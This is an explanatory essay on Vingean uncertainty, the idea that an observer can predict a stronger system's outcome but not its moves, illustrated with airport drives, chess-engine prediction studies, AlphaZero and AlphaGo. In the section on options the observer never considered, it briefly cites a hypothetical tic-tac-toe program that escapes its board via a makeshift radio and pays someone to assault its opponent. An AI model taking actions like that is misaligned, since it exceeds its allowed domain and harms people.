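# Predicting outcomes without predicting actions in systems smarter or more inventive than their observers

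## What it means to predict an outcome but not the actions

An observer can be more confident about the outcome a capable system will reach than about any action it will take to get there. A weak chess player facing a strong engine expects to lose but cannot predict the engine's next move. Writers on artificial intelligence call this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who doubted that authors could portray minds greater than their own. People are in the same position when they rely on someone to make decisions they could not have made themselves, as a patient relies on a surgeon.

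The standard example comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He does not know the neighbourhood, so he cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each intersection, let alone the whole route. Yet he is confident that the car will reach the airport. He was confident before he got in, since otherwise he would have found another way to get to his flight. If the friend had lived on the far side of the city, the turns would have been different but his prediction would have been the same.

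In an invented example, a driver's route to the airport has 20 intersections with three ways onward at each, which makes about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. A passenger with a good sense of direction, who guesses each turn correctly 60 percent of the time, would get all 20 right about once in 27,000 drives. The same passenger can still be justified in giving a 97 percent probability to catching the flight.

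Each turn in this example is an *action*, a single choice that a system makes. Arrival is an *outcome*, the state that a run of actions leads to, described in only as much detail as the forecast requires. The passenger is the *observer*, the person or model that makes the forecast with limited knowledge and computing power. The friend has *competence*, meaning he reliably achieves his aims in a given environment.

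Forecasting an outcome means forecasting that the end state will fall inside some class, and how broad that class is matters a good deal. The forecast "at the airport before the flight closes" leaves open the lane, the terminal door and the minute of arrival, so a very large number of end states would make it true. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Aiming at the target* (2008) about a trip to the supermarket, where the driver steers toward a region of possible end states.

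Yudkowsky used chess to ask what it means to believe that someone is skilled. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. Asked to guess either man's next move, he can only look for the best move he can see, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects how he divides his probability among three classes of final position (wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G), but not his predictions of single moves. If one observer gives Kasparov a 40 percent chance of winning and another gives him 75 percent, they expect about 40 and 75 wins over a hundred games, a difference that luck would rarely hide.

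A forecast is worthless if the class of outcomes it predicts is too wide. "The car will still be on Earth this evening" is nearly certain, but a passenger learns nothing about the driver from it. Yudkowsky's test is whether a large set of possible end states would prove the forecast wrong. "Kasparov wins" passes because any drawn or lost position would refute it. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that someone who is 99.9999 percent sure the outcome will fall in a class containing 99.9999 percent of all states knows nothing.

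### How this differs from forecasting a planet

Most scientific prediction works by calculating the intermediate steps. To forecast the Solar System precisely, an astronomer models all the major bodies and runs the model forward step by step, so calculating where Mars will be in ten years also gives its position on the days between. Some simple systems allow a shortcut. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that starts heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. We can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes, without picturing each turn, because a hundred is even. But the same shortcut works for minute 37, so anyone who can predict the coin's final state can also predict its states along the way.

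The passenger's model cannot usefully predict the next turn, and it does not take the starting point as an input. It relies on the driver wanting his passenger to make the flight, planning well enough to get there, and knowing the city. Yudkowsky remarks that knowing the city is a very abstract relation between the driver and the city, since the passenger can believe it holds without knowing a single street name. For the same reason, competence depends on the environment, and the same driver might miss the flight in a city he had never seen. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives a chess version, in which a novice cannot imagine everything a modern engine might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

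A modeler can predict a target's behavior from its goals or by simulating it step by step, and these two methods are the ends of a scale. *Relative Abstracted Agency*, an online essay, calls the first "terminalizing". The modeler works out which outcomes rank highly by the target's goals and predicts those, with little attention to particular actions or paths. Which method works better depends on the modeler as much as on the target.

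Several readers of Yudkowsky's post doubted that predicting an outcome without predicting the actions is special to intelligent systems. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end in the hole at the bottom. Another reader gave a good answer, using a simplified machine made of tubes with forks where the ball falls left or right at random. An observer who has the right probabilities for every fork can derive from them that the ball reaches the bottom, without any idea of where the ball is "trying" to go. A weak player cannot derive the result of Kasparov's game from the probabilities they can put on each separate move, and has to add that Kasparov is trying to win. The ball and an intelligent system also respond differently to obstacles. If someone plugs the hole, the ball stops at the plug, whereas a driver who meets a closed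 road takes another one.

The thermostat comparison is harder to dismiss. A reader who knew control theory, the engineering of systems that hold a quantity at a target, wrote that there was nothing strange about the airport drive. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable indefinitely, but the times when the heating switches on are not, because they depend on the weather and on how many people visit. The temperature stays constant because the thermostat varies the heating to keep it there. On this view, Kasparov differs from the thermostat only in how little anyone knows about his method, and his record is enough to justify predicting that he will win.

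The airport example seems right, and it shows that an outcome can be more predictable than the actions even when the system is very stupid. But the observers in the heating and airport examples mainly lack facts. Someone with a weather forecast and a guest list could work out roughly when the heating will come on, and a passenger with a street map and a traffic report could name most of the turns. The weak chess player already sees the whole board and lacks only the ability to work out what follows from it, which is the limitation that interested Vinge.

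Since the shortage is the observer's, the same system can look quite different to two observers. *Vingean agency*, a post by Abram Demski, describes Bob, who believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob cannot predict what Alice will do, so he can refine his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for her objectives. If Bob comes to understand more than Alice does, he can predict her actions directly and no longer needs to reason from her goals. Demski thinks ants are near that point for him, because he already understands how they find the food in his house. He still mostly thinks of them as creatures that find food, because that takes less computation. Likewise, a second local in the back seat of the airport car would predict the turns, and would agree with the visitor about the arrival.

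### Where the idea came from

The idea began as a difficulty in writing fiction. *Analog* published Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966. Its natural sequel would have been about the first human with an amplified mind, but Vinge never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, where he wrote that extrapolating technology had left him "precipitated over an abyss".

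Campbell's objection applies most strongly to novelists, because a story is made of actions. The author has to work out what the amplified human says at breakfast and how she gets out of the locked room, which would take something like her ability. (The argument that a weaker mind cannot foresee a stronger one's exact choices has conditions and exceptions.) A forecaster who only wants to know whether she gets out has an easier job.

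Vinge extended the idea from fiction to the real future. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to a computing conference, he traced its development from an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 to a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and that existing models of the world would then have to be discarded. Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, had felt the effect first. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future.

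The essay leaves room for some knowledge of what lies beyond the wall, though the phrase "prediction horizon" has encouraged the reading that nothing beyond it can be known.

Vinge forecast the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence without forecasting the steps that would lead to it. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he expected that the event setting it off would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He also guessed at what would happen afterward. He thought the best guesses would come from considering minds that are better than human minds as well as faster, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might still produce no human insight. He guessed, for example, that these minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows.

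Yampolskiy (2019) reads Vinge as describing a horizon beyond which people can predict nothing, and his *Unpredictability of AI* collects several replies that push back harder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would spread through space in a spherical wave at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that the values of whoever builds it would determine which of a fairly small number of end states the world settles into. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to say that no useful predictions are possible, and proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Like the passenger, Bostrom predicts a class of end states from an aim and an ability, but he has no record of past arrivals, and nobody has yet been able to check his forecasts.

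Yudkowsky made the situation a subject in its own right in three posts, published daily from 24 to 26 October 2008. In the first, he distinguished the unpredictability of an intelligent opponent from the noise of a random number generator. In the second, he described the airport drive. He thought "intelligence" was too narrow a word and preferred "optimization process", which also covers natural selection, where a biologist cannot predict the exact form of the next organism.

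The name became established on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the term for the state people enter when they consider sufficiently intelligent programs and become less confident of predicting the exact actions but more confident of the final outcome. Its main example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The programmers gave up any chance of intuiting its exact moves when they made it stronger than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win. The page rejects the claim that people are "epistemically helpless" about beings smarter than themselves.

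The phrase covers two claims, and one can be true without the other. One describes a trend, in which a system's actions become harder to predict and the outcome easier to predict as the system improves. The other is a comparison, in which one observer of one system is more certain of the result than of the moves. The comparison is easier to test, and it can be false. When two equally strong masters play, a weak spectator can predict neither the moves nor the winner. Yampolskiy, writing about Deep Blue and the later game-playing program AlphaZero, says the developers could predict only that their systems would try to win. Knowing a system's aim is enough to predict that. Predicting that it will win also requires judging its competence against the particular opponent.

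### Systems that keep inventing

Chess games and airport drives end, and everyone involved knows what would count as success. Other systems keep producing new things. In AlphaEvolve, for example, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to computer programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the better ones become the starting points for further proposals. Each program is an *artifact*, one product of the system. Researchers call a system an open-ended generator, roughly, if it keeps producing artifacts that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. A person watching such a system may have no idea what the next program will look like, and may be unable to list the kinds of program that could appear.

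Whether an observer can still predict anything about the generator depends on what he asks. He might ask about *objective attainment*, such as whether the system will find a program that beats a stated score within a month. He might ask about *direction*, meaning how the artifacts as a whole change over time in features he has picked, such as program length or running time. Or he might ask about *aggregate effects*, such as how many of the next ten thousand programs will pass the evaluator, or how much computation they will save in total. An answer to any of these questions covers many possible histories, as "Kasparov wins" does. But the passenger was confident because the driver wanted to reach one known place and had the skill to get there, and a generator may have no such goal.

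## Why a stronger player's moves cannot be foreseen, and how far that is true

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A weak chess player, for example, cannot predict exactly where Deep Blue will play, because anyone who could would be able to play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

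### The argument, premise by premise

A club player cannot always predict Deep Blue's move before her clock runs out. If she could, she could play Deep Blue's moves against a grandmaster and get Deep Blue's results, because the result of a chess game depends only on the moves. Her actual results are far worse than that.

Each step depends on a condition. She must be able to predict the engine's move in every position that arises in her own games, not just in openings she has memorised, and she must do so in time to play it. Once she can name an action, performing it must also take little more work. This is true of chess moves, proofs and lines of code, but not of tennis, where a spectator may know that the champion will hit the next ball down the line and still be unable to hit that shot.

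The conclusion also rules out only a perfect record of prediction. The number of moves she must miss depends on how much each miss lowers her expected score, assuming Deep Blue plays the rest of the game. Suppose Deep Blue would score 90 percent against some opponent and she can score at most 30 percent. If she plays the moves she predicts Deep Blue would make, her misses must account for at least the 60-point difference. Over 40 moves, she must miss at least 12 if the average miss loses 5 points, but at least 3 if it loses 20. She could therefore predict 37 of Deep Blue's 40 moves and still score only 30 percent.

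### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals.

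If "predict" means predicting every decision, Yampolskiy's proof repeats the chess argument and shows that prediction must fail somewhere. He accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible. He adds that the limitation is particularly pronounced for superintelligent systems in novel domains. That may well be true, but the proof doesn't measure how often prediction fails, so it doesn't support this claim.

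The weak step is the inference that anyone who makes the same decisions as the system must be as smart as it is. That depends on how the person arrives at the decisions. Someone who reads the system's choices off a second copy of it makes the same decisions without becoming any smarter.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem as closely related. Under this result from computer science, no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavior. The theorem doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is, so it cannot explain why more capable systems would be harder to predict. It also doesn't rule out predicting what particular programs will do.

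### Pencil, paper and a second copy

A reader commenting on Arbital's page asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations by hand. In principle, a person could. If a program took a billion simple steps to choose a move, a person doing one step a second without sleep would need about 32 years to work it out. The reader suspected that a stronger player's moves are unforeseeable only when time is limited, and I think most people who consider the example will agree.

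Arbital's statement includes a related proviso, that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". With such aid, the club player can easily predict the moves by running a copy of the program. This is consistent with the claim that anyone who could predict the moves could play as well as the program, because she and the copy together do play that well, though she is no better at chess herself.

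Extra time has the same effect. An amateur with a week and a good library for each move might predict most of the moves a grandmaster chooses in ten seconds. She still wouldn't play like a grandmaster at normal speed, but with a week per move she might play as well as one who has only ten seconds.

The principle withstands these objections if it compares what people can do with the same time and tools. Anyone who can predict a system's every move can also play as well as the system, given the same time and tools. So an observer who plays worse than the system under those conditions must also mispredict its moves under them, often enough and badly enough to account for the difference in play.

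The principle does not apply where nobody can play better than the observer. Yudkowsky gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. The human may still fail to predict the exact move, because several squares can be equally good. This failure does not put the human at a disadvantage or show that the other player is stronger.

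### How often weaker predictors get the move right

A weak observer naturally predicts that a stronger player will make the move the observer would choose. We can therefore measure how accurate such predictions are by counting how often a weaker and a stronger player choose the same move in the same position.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, sorted games from Lichess, an online chess site, by the players' ratings, which are calculated from past results and average about 1500 on that site. They removed opening moves and rushed moves, which left roughly 500,000 positions for each of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, chose the human's move 41 percent of the time in the 1900 band when it searched to depth 15, and about 36 percent of the time in the 1100 band. A player rated 1100 who predicted that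 Stockfish would choose the same move he did would therefore have been right in over a third of positions. A random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time, since a chess position has around 30 legal moves.

Predictors closer in strength to the engine predict its moves more often. Stockfish searching to depth 5 picked the depth-15 move 47 percent of the time, and this rose to 63 percent at depth 9 and 69 percent at depth 11.

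One can also train a predictor on the engine itself. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, better known by its earlier title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the scores without looking ahead. On positions from games outside the training set, a small network of 9 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the games, chose Stockfish's top move 63 percent of the time. A network of the same size trained to copy only Stockfish's chosen move did so 57 percent of the time.

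The network that predicted better also played much better. In a tournament it finished 492 rating points ahead of the direct copier, which under the usual formula means an expected score of about 94 percent in a game between them. Some of the lead came from having more data, since the scores of all legal moves supply about thirty times as many training examples as the best moves alone. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both networks the same number of examples, the lead was still about 250 points.

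The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, which gives it an expected score of about 9 percent against that version. It averaged 57 milliseconds a move, while Stockfish averaged about 1,500. This fits the resource version of the principle, which implies that a very good imitator with a fraction of the computing time should still fall well short.

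A near miss can lead to a worse result even when the substitute move is good. In a winning position from one of these games, a network had one move that forced checkmate in three and another that forced it in five. Both fell in its highest score category, so its scores did not favor the quicker one, and it had no memory of which plan it was following. Ruoss and colleagues found that in such positions their networks sometimes switched between winning plans until they drew or even lost. To fix this, they let Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was nearly won.

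Even the strongest predictors of chess moves fall well short of 100 percent. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who looks for statistical signs of computer cheating in chess, writes in University at Buffalo's *Predicating Predictivity* that engines agree with each other "barely 75–80%" of the time in his tests. Most of these engines are far stronger than any human, so a gap in ability doesn't explain why one can't always predict another's move. Some of the disagreement must come from positions with several good moves, and Regan notes that the makers of competing engines may design them to disagree on certain kinds of move. A hit rate of 63 percent is therefore more impressive than it would be if 100 percent were achievable.

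### Do moves get harder to predict as the player gets stronger?

Another claim on Arbital is that a program's moves become harder to predict as it gets stronger. Yampolskiy similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise is roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the system. Neither claim follows from Vinge's Principle, which is only that the weaker player cannot predict all of the stronger player's moves.

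Arbital's claim that a stronger player's moves are harder to predict seems right for an observer who first thinks a player is his equal and then learns that she is much better, since he should now allow for her seeing things he cannot. Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov and Mr. G counts against the claim, since Yudkowsky would have guessed the same move for either man. When both players are far better than the observer, he has no reason to spread his guesses more widely for one than for the other.

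Whether his guesses will be right equally often has to be tested. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared several programs in the positions described above, and their results were mixed. The table shows the share of positions in which each of three predictors chose the same move as Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing itself. The four columns are versions of Leela from successive stages of its training, with the weakest on the left. The numbers in their names are internal ratings, which cannot be compared with human ones.

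| Predictor | Leela 1600 | Leela 2200 | Leela 2700 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000, an early version | 44% | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| Maia 1100, trained on human games | 39% | 48% | 54% | 57% |
| Stockfish at depth 15 | 28% | 35% | 40% | 47% |

The claim holds when the predictor is Leela 1000, an early version of Leela, because stronger versions are steadily harder for it to predict. Leela 1000 had barely moved on from random play, and had most in common with the versions that came just after it. Maia 1100 shows the opposite pattern. Maia is a family of networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained to predict human moves, and Maia 1100 learned only from players rated between 1100 and 1199. The strongest Leela was still the easiest for it to predict, probably because Maia picks the most common choice among thousands of ordinary players, which leaves out most individual blunders.

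Stronger humans are easier to predict as well, at least for networks trained on many games. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which takes the players' ratings as input along with the position. Its training games came from Lichess and were sampled so that all skill levels counted equally. *Matilda* (2026) then tested two sizes of Maia-3 on human decisions in slower games than those it had trained on. The smaller network correctly predicted 51.9 percent of moves by players rated 900–1200. Its accuracy rose with each rating band to 58.8 percent for players rated 2500–2800, then fell to 56.8 percent above 2800. The drop might be an early effect of Vinge's Principle, but players at that level are few and unusual, and an older network, Maia-2, showed the same dip.

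A more capable predictor helps most when the player is strong. The larger network was 2.4 points better than the smaller one at predicting players in the 2500–2800 band, but only 0.2 points better at predicting the weakest players, who may make mistakes that no one could foresee, even with unlimited computing power.

Regan reports a similar pattern over the board in the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). The share of a player's moves that match an engine's first choice rises linearly with the player's rating. An engine that always guessed its own first choice would therefore predict grandmasters' moves more accurately than beginners'.

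McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their predictors did better when the best move was much better than the second best, and also when the human had played a good move. Some positions have only one good move, such as recapturing a piece, which any competent player will find but a weak player can miss in many ways. More skill can therefore make a player more predictable by removing errors, and less predictable by adding ideas that the observer doesn't have. Which effect is larger depends on the observer, and the rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence accounts only for the second.

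### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If the unpredictable part of a stronger player's game consists of ideas, weaker players might be able to learn them. Weaker and stronger players already share many concepts, which would help. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, although it had learned only by playing itself.

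Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a simple pattern in the network's activity that separated them. They kept a pattern only if it helped another program learn to play such positions and carried information missing from human games. In one of the resulting positions, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept an advantage, according to Schut and colleagues.

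Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

The four players named AlphaZero's move in 0, 33, 25 and 38 percent of the puzzles before the lesson, and in 42, 58, 42 and 44 percent after it. Together, they named it in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before and 24 of 52 (46 percent) after. These players are among the best in the world, but the puzzles were selected to be hard for humans, so their scores cannot be compared with the percentages for ordinary positions.

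All four improved, but the evidence is thin. The fourth grandmaster's gain was a single extra puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing the calculations in between, so some of the gain could be practice or luck. The wording is slightly more cautious in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), where the results "suggest" an improvement rather than "show" one, as in the preprint.

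The players' comments are more informative than the scores. In the last stage they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. One grandmaster considered a pawn advance but wrongly rejected it because the opponent could answer with a rook move that kept extra material. AlphaZero judged that the rook would be badly placed there. Schut and colleagues suspect that grandmasters fall back on familiar strategies even after learning a new one.

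So part of the gap can probably be closed, which doesn't contradict Vinge's Principle, since a grandmaster who foresees more of AlphaZero's moves has become a better player in those positions. Some of the gap may be beyond teaching, because nobody can teach a grandmaster to search as fast as a computer. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power, new ways of reasoning, and knowledge that humans lack as possible sources of superhuman ability, and they worked only on the last two.

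### Options the observer never considered

Vinge's Principle concerns which option a system will take, but an observer may not even know what the options are. Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A novice facing a modern chess engine is in this position, but the tic-tac-toe player is not, because tic-tac-toe is small enough to search completely.

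He reserves *strong* uncontainability for an agent that uses facts the observer doesn't have, so that the observer would not recognise the winning strategy even if shown it beforehand. His example is an attempt to cool a house in the eleventh century. People then would have understood bringing cold water from the river and running it over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

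AlphaZero falls somewhere between the novice's engine and the air conditioner. The grandmasters saw some of its moves in advance but did not recognise them as best. After reading a few lines of calculation, they could usually explain why the moves were strong. Chess has fixed rules that both sides know, so a grandmaster never misjudges a position because of an unknown law of nature.

Yudkowsky also allows for agents that are uncontainable without being more capable. A program might constantly surprise humans by searching a part of the space of options that they handle badly, yet do worse than them overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way. In the chess data, a weak player was also hard to foresee. Stockfish at depth 15 matched the near-random Leela 1000 in only 23 percent of positions, against 47 percent for the strongest Leela. Surprising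 moves therefore show an observer that a system differs from him, but he needs other evidence, such as its results, to tell whether it is better.

Confidence that a system is containable depends on drawing the boundary of its domain correctly. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors to act as a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. He uses this far-fetched example to point out that every game, and every computer that plays one, is part of a much more complicated world. A human who knows perfect tic-tac-toe can list every move on the board, but that knowledge doesn't help predict what a program might do off the board.

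## Why the outcome can be more certain than the moves

An observer's best forecasts of each of a strong player's moves may provide almost no information about who will win. The observer's belief about the result has a different basis. Arbital illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess program based on Deep Blue. Yudkowsky used the same example in 2008, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue.

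### A player built from a forecast

Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a club player puts a probability on every legal move. Her forecasts are calibrated, so Deep Blue plays the moves she marks at 10 percent about one time in ten. She could be calibrated just by giving every legal move the same probability. With 20 legal moves, each would get 5 percent, and exactly one of the 20 would be played. She can do better by shifting probability from moves that obviously lose a piece to moves that look sensible.

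In each position, RandomBlue picks a move at random, using the probabilities its human opponent would give to Deep Blue's moves. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Deep Blue will take a pawn, RandomBlue takes the pawn 30 percent of the time. Her forecast of RandomBlue's next move is therefore identical to her forecast of Deep Blue's, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

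The two opponents differ in when they make the moves she thinks unlikely. Suppose that in each position she gives a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look like blunders to her. Since she is calibrated, each opponent will make about two such moves in a 40-move game. Deep Blue makes them when there is a good reason she has missed. RandomBlue makes them at random, so they are nearly always real blunders, and it has only a 13 percent chance of getting through the game without one.

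RandomBlue also plays worse than the club player herself. It has only her chess knowledge, and while she would always play the best move she could find, RandomBlue plays that move only with the probability she assigns to Deep Blue playing it. RandomBlue would play better if she became a better player, and if she could predict Deep Blue's move with certainty in every position, it would play exactly like Deep Blue.

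Unpredictable moves alone do not make a player more likely to win or to lose. A club player can be almost certain of beating an opponent that chooses uniformly at random among all legal moves, even though that opponent's moves are at least as hard to predict as Deep Blue's.

### Why only a limited observer can hold both forecasts

In chess, the moves determine the result. Anyone who has a probability for every move in every position can therefore find the probability of any complete game by multiplying the probabilities of its moves. Adding up the probabilities of the games that Black wins gives the probability that Black wins. So two opponents with the same move probabilities in every position have the same chance of winning against the same play.

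A logically omniscient observer, who knows every consequence of her beliefs, would notice that her forecasts of Deep Blue's moves imply that it plays as badly as RandomBlue. She would have to change either those forecasts or her belief that Deep Blue will win. The club player never notices this conflict because she cannot do the calculation. With 20 options at each of 40 moves, one side alone has about 10^52 possible move sequences. She forecasts the move in each position as it arises and bases her belief about the result on what she knows of Deep Blue's aim and past games.

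The airport passenger lacks facts rather than computing power. Even if he could work out every logical consequence of what he knows, he could consistently assign the same probabilities to his friend's turns as to those of a driver who rolls dice with matching odds, and still expect only his friend to reach the airport. This is because his friend chooses turns that fit the streets, while the other driver's turns would fit them only by luck.

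In both cases, the move forecasts cover how often the player makes each choice. The result also depends on whether the player makes that choice when it is a good one, and two players who make it equally often can differ completely in when they make it.

### Why a surprising move can be good or bad news

Suppose a queen sacrifice is possible in a certain type of chess position. In one of every 50 such positions, the sacrifice gives a 99 percent chance of winning, and in the other 49 it gives only a 5 percent chance. The best ordinary move always gives an 80 percent chance. A strong player who can tell these positions apart sacrifices the queen 2 percent of the time, so an observer who can't tell them apart should forecast a 2 percent chance of the sacrifice. A player who chooses moves at random according to that forecast also sacrifices the queen 2 percent of the time, but without regard to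 the position.

Before either player moves, the observer gives the strong player about an 80 percent chance of winning and the random player about 79 percent. She thinks a queen sacrifice is equally unlikely from both. If the strong player then gives up the queen, her estimate of that player's chance of winning rises to 99 percent. If the random player does, it drops to about 7 percent.

Arbital explains that if Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above every alternative, including the one she thought best. She may have overrated her preferred move, but a move that looked poor to her is more likely to have been rated highest because it was much better than she realised. RandomBlue doesn't compare moves, so its choice gives her no reason to think better of the move it plays.

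The best-known real example is AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, which played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, in Seoul in March 2016. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a position where professionals would usually play closer to the side. One English-language commentator called the move very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. David Silver, who led the research team, later said the program had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game, and it won the match 4–1.

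The 1 in 10,000 was a forecast of human play, much like the club player's forecast of Deep Blue. A program that drew its moves at random from that forecast would also play there once in 10,000 such positions. More than 300 points were still empty, and most of the ones that humans almost never choose in such a position are bad. A spectator who saw the random program play one of them would be right to expect it to lose. But AlphaGo had won the first game and beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October, so there was good reason to suspect that move 37 had a purpose.

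This way of reading surprises works only if the player really is stronger. In the fourth game, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had not prepared for. The program answered badly and then played several moves that baffled spectators. Those moves really were poor, and Lee won. A surprising move also may not help an observer tell which kind of player she faces. In the queen example, both players sacrifice equally often, so an observer who thought each was equally likely to be her opponent would still think so after seeing the sacrifice. She would put her opponent's chance of winning at about 53 percent.

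### A worked example

In an invented game, a player makes a single choice among *n* moves. Each move independently has a 1/3 chance of being strong. Strong moves win 90 percent of the time, and weak moves win 30 percent of the time. The observer can't tell strong moves from weak ones, so she gives each move a 1/*n* probability of being chosen.

A random mover picks a strong move a third of the time and wins with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.50, whatever *n* is. A mover who can see which moves are strong picks a strong move whenever one exists. The chance that all *n* moves are weak is (2/3)^*n*, so this mover wins with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × (1 − (2/3)^*n*).

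The table gives uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among *n* equally likely moves has log₂ *n* bits.

| Number of moves | Uncertainty about the move | Random mover wins | Sighted mover wins | Uncertainty about the sighted mover's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 bits |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
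| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 bits |
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits |

As the number of available moves grows, the sighted mover's choice gets harder to predict and the result gets easier to predict. With 20 moves, the observer correctly predicts the move once in 20 attempts, but she is right nine times in ten if she predicts a win. Her move forecasts are the same for the random mover, but she can't predict its result better than a coin toss, however many moves there are.

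She also learns about the moves from the sighted mover's choice. Before it, each of the 20 moves had a one-in-three chance of being strong. Afterward, the chosen move is almost certainly strong. If the random mover had chosen it, its chance would still be one in three.

Changing the mover's aim reverses the likely result. If the sighted mover wants to lose, he picks a weak move whenever there is one, and he wins 32 percent of the time with three moves to choose from and 30 percent with 20. The observer still gives each move a probability of 1/*n*. To forecast the result, she has to know what the mover wants, which is often the harder part.

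The mover's chance of winning also depends on how well he judges moves. Suppose he judges each move correctly only 80 percent of the time and picks among those that look strong to him. He then wins 63 percent of the time with three moves to choose from and 70 percent with 20. More options can't raise his win rate above 70 percent, because only two-thirds of the moves that look strong to him are strong.

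### The value of choosing after looking

The sighted mover's advantage is an instance of a general inequality. Let V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ be the values of the options, which the observer does not know. Then

E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)] ≥ max(E[V₁], …, E[Vₙ]),

where E means the average over everything the observer thinks possible. The left side is the expected value for someone who finds out the values and then chooses. The right side is the expected value for someone who must choose the option that looks best in advance. The inequality holds because, in every possible case, the best option is at least as good as the one chosen in advance, so the same is true on average. In the example with 20 moves, the left side is 0.90 and the right side is 0.50.

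A player who knows only part of the truth also does at least as well as the observer on average, provided he knows everything she knows and uses his knowledge properly. She can expect this without knowing which option he will take. The inequality gives only a minimum, and how far he exceeds it depends on the situation.

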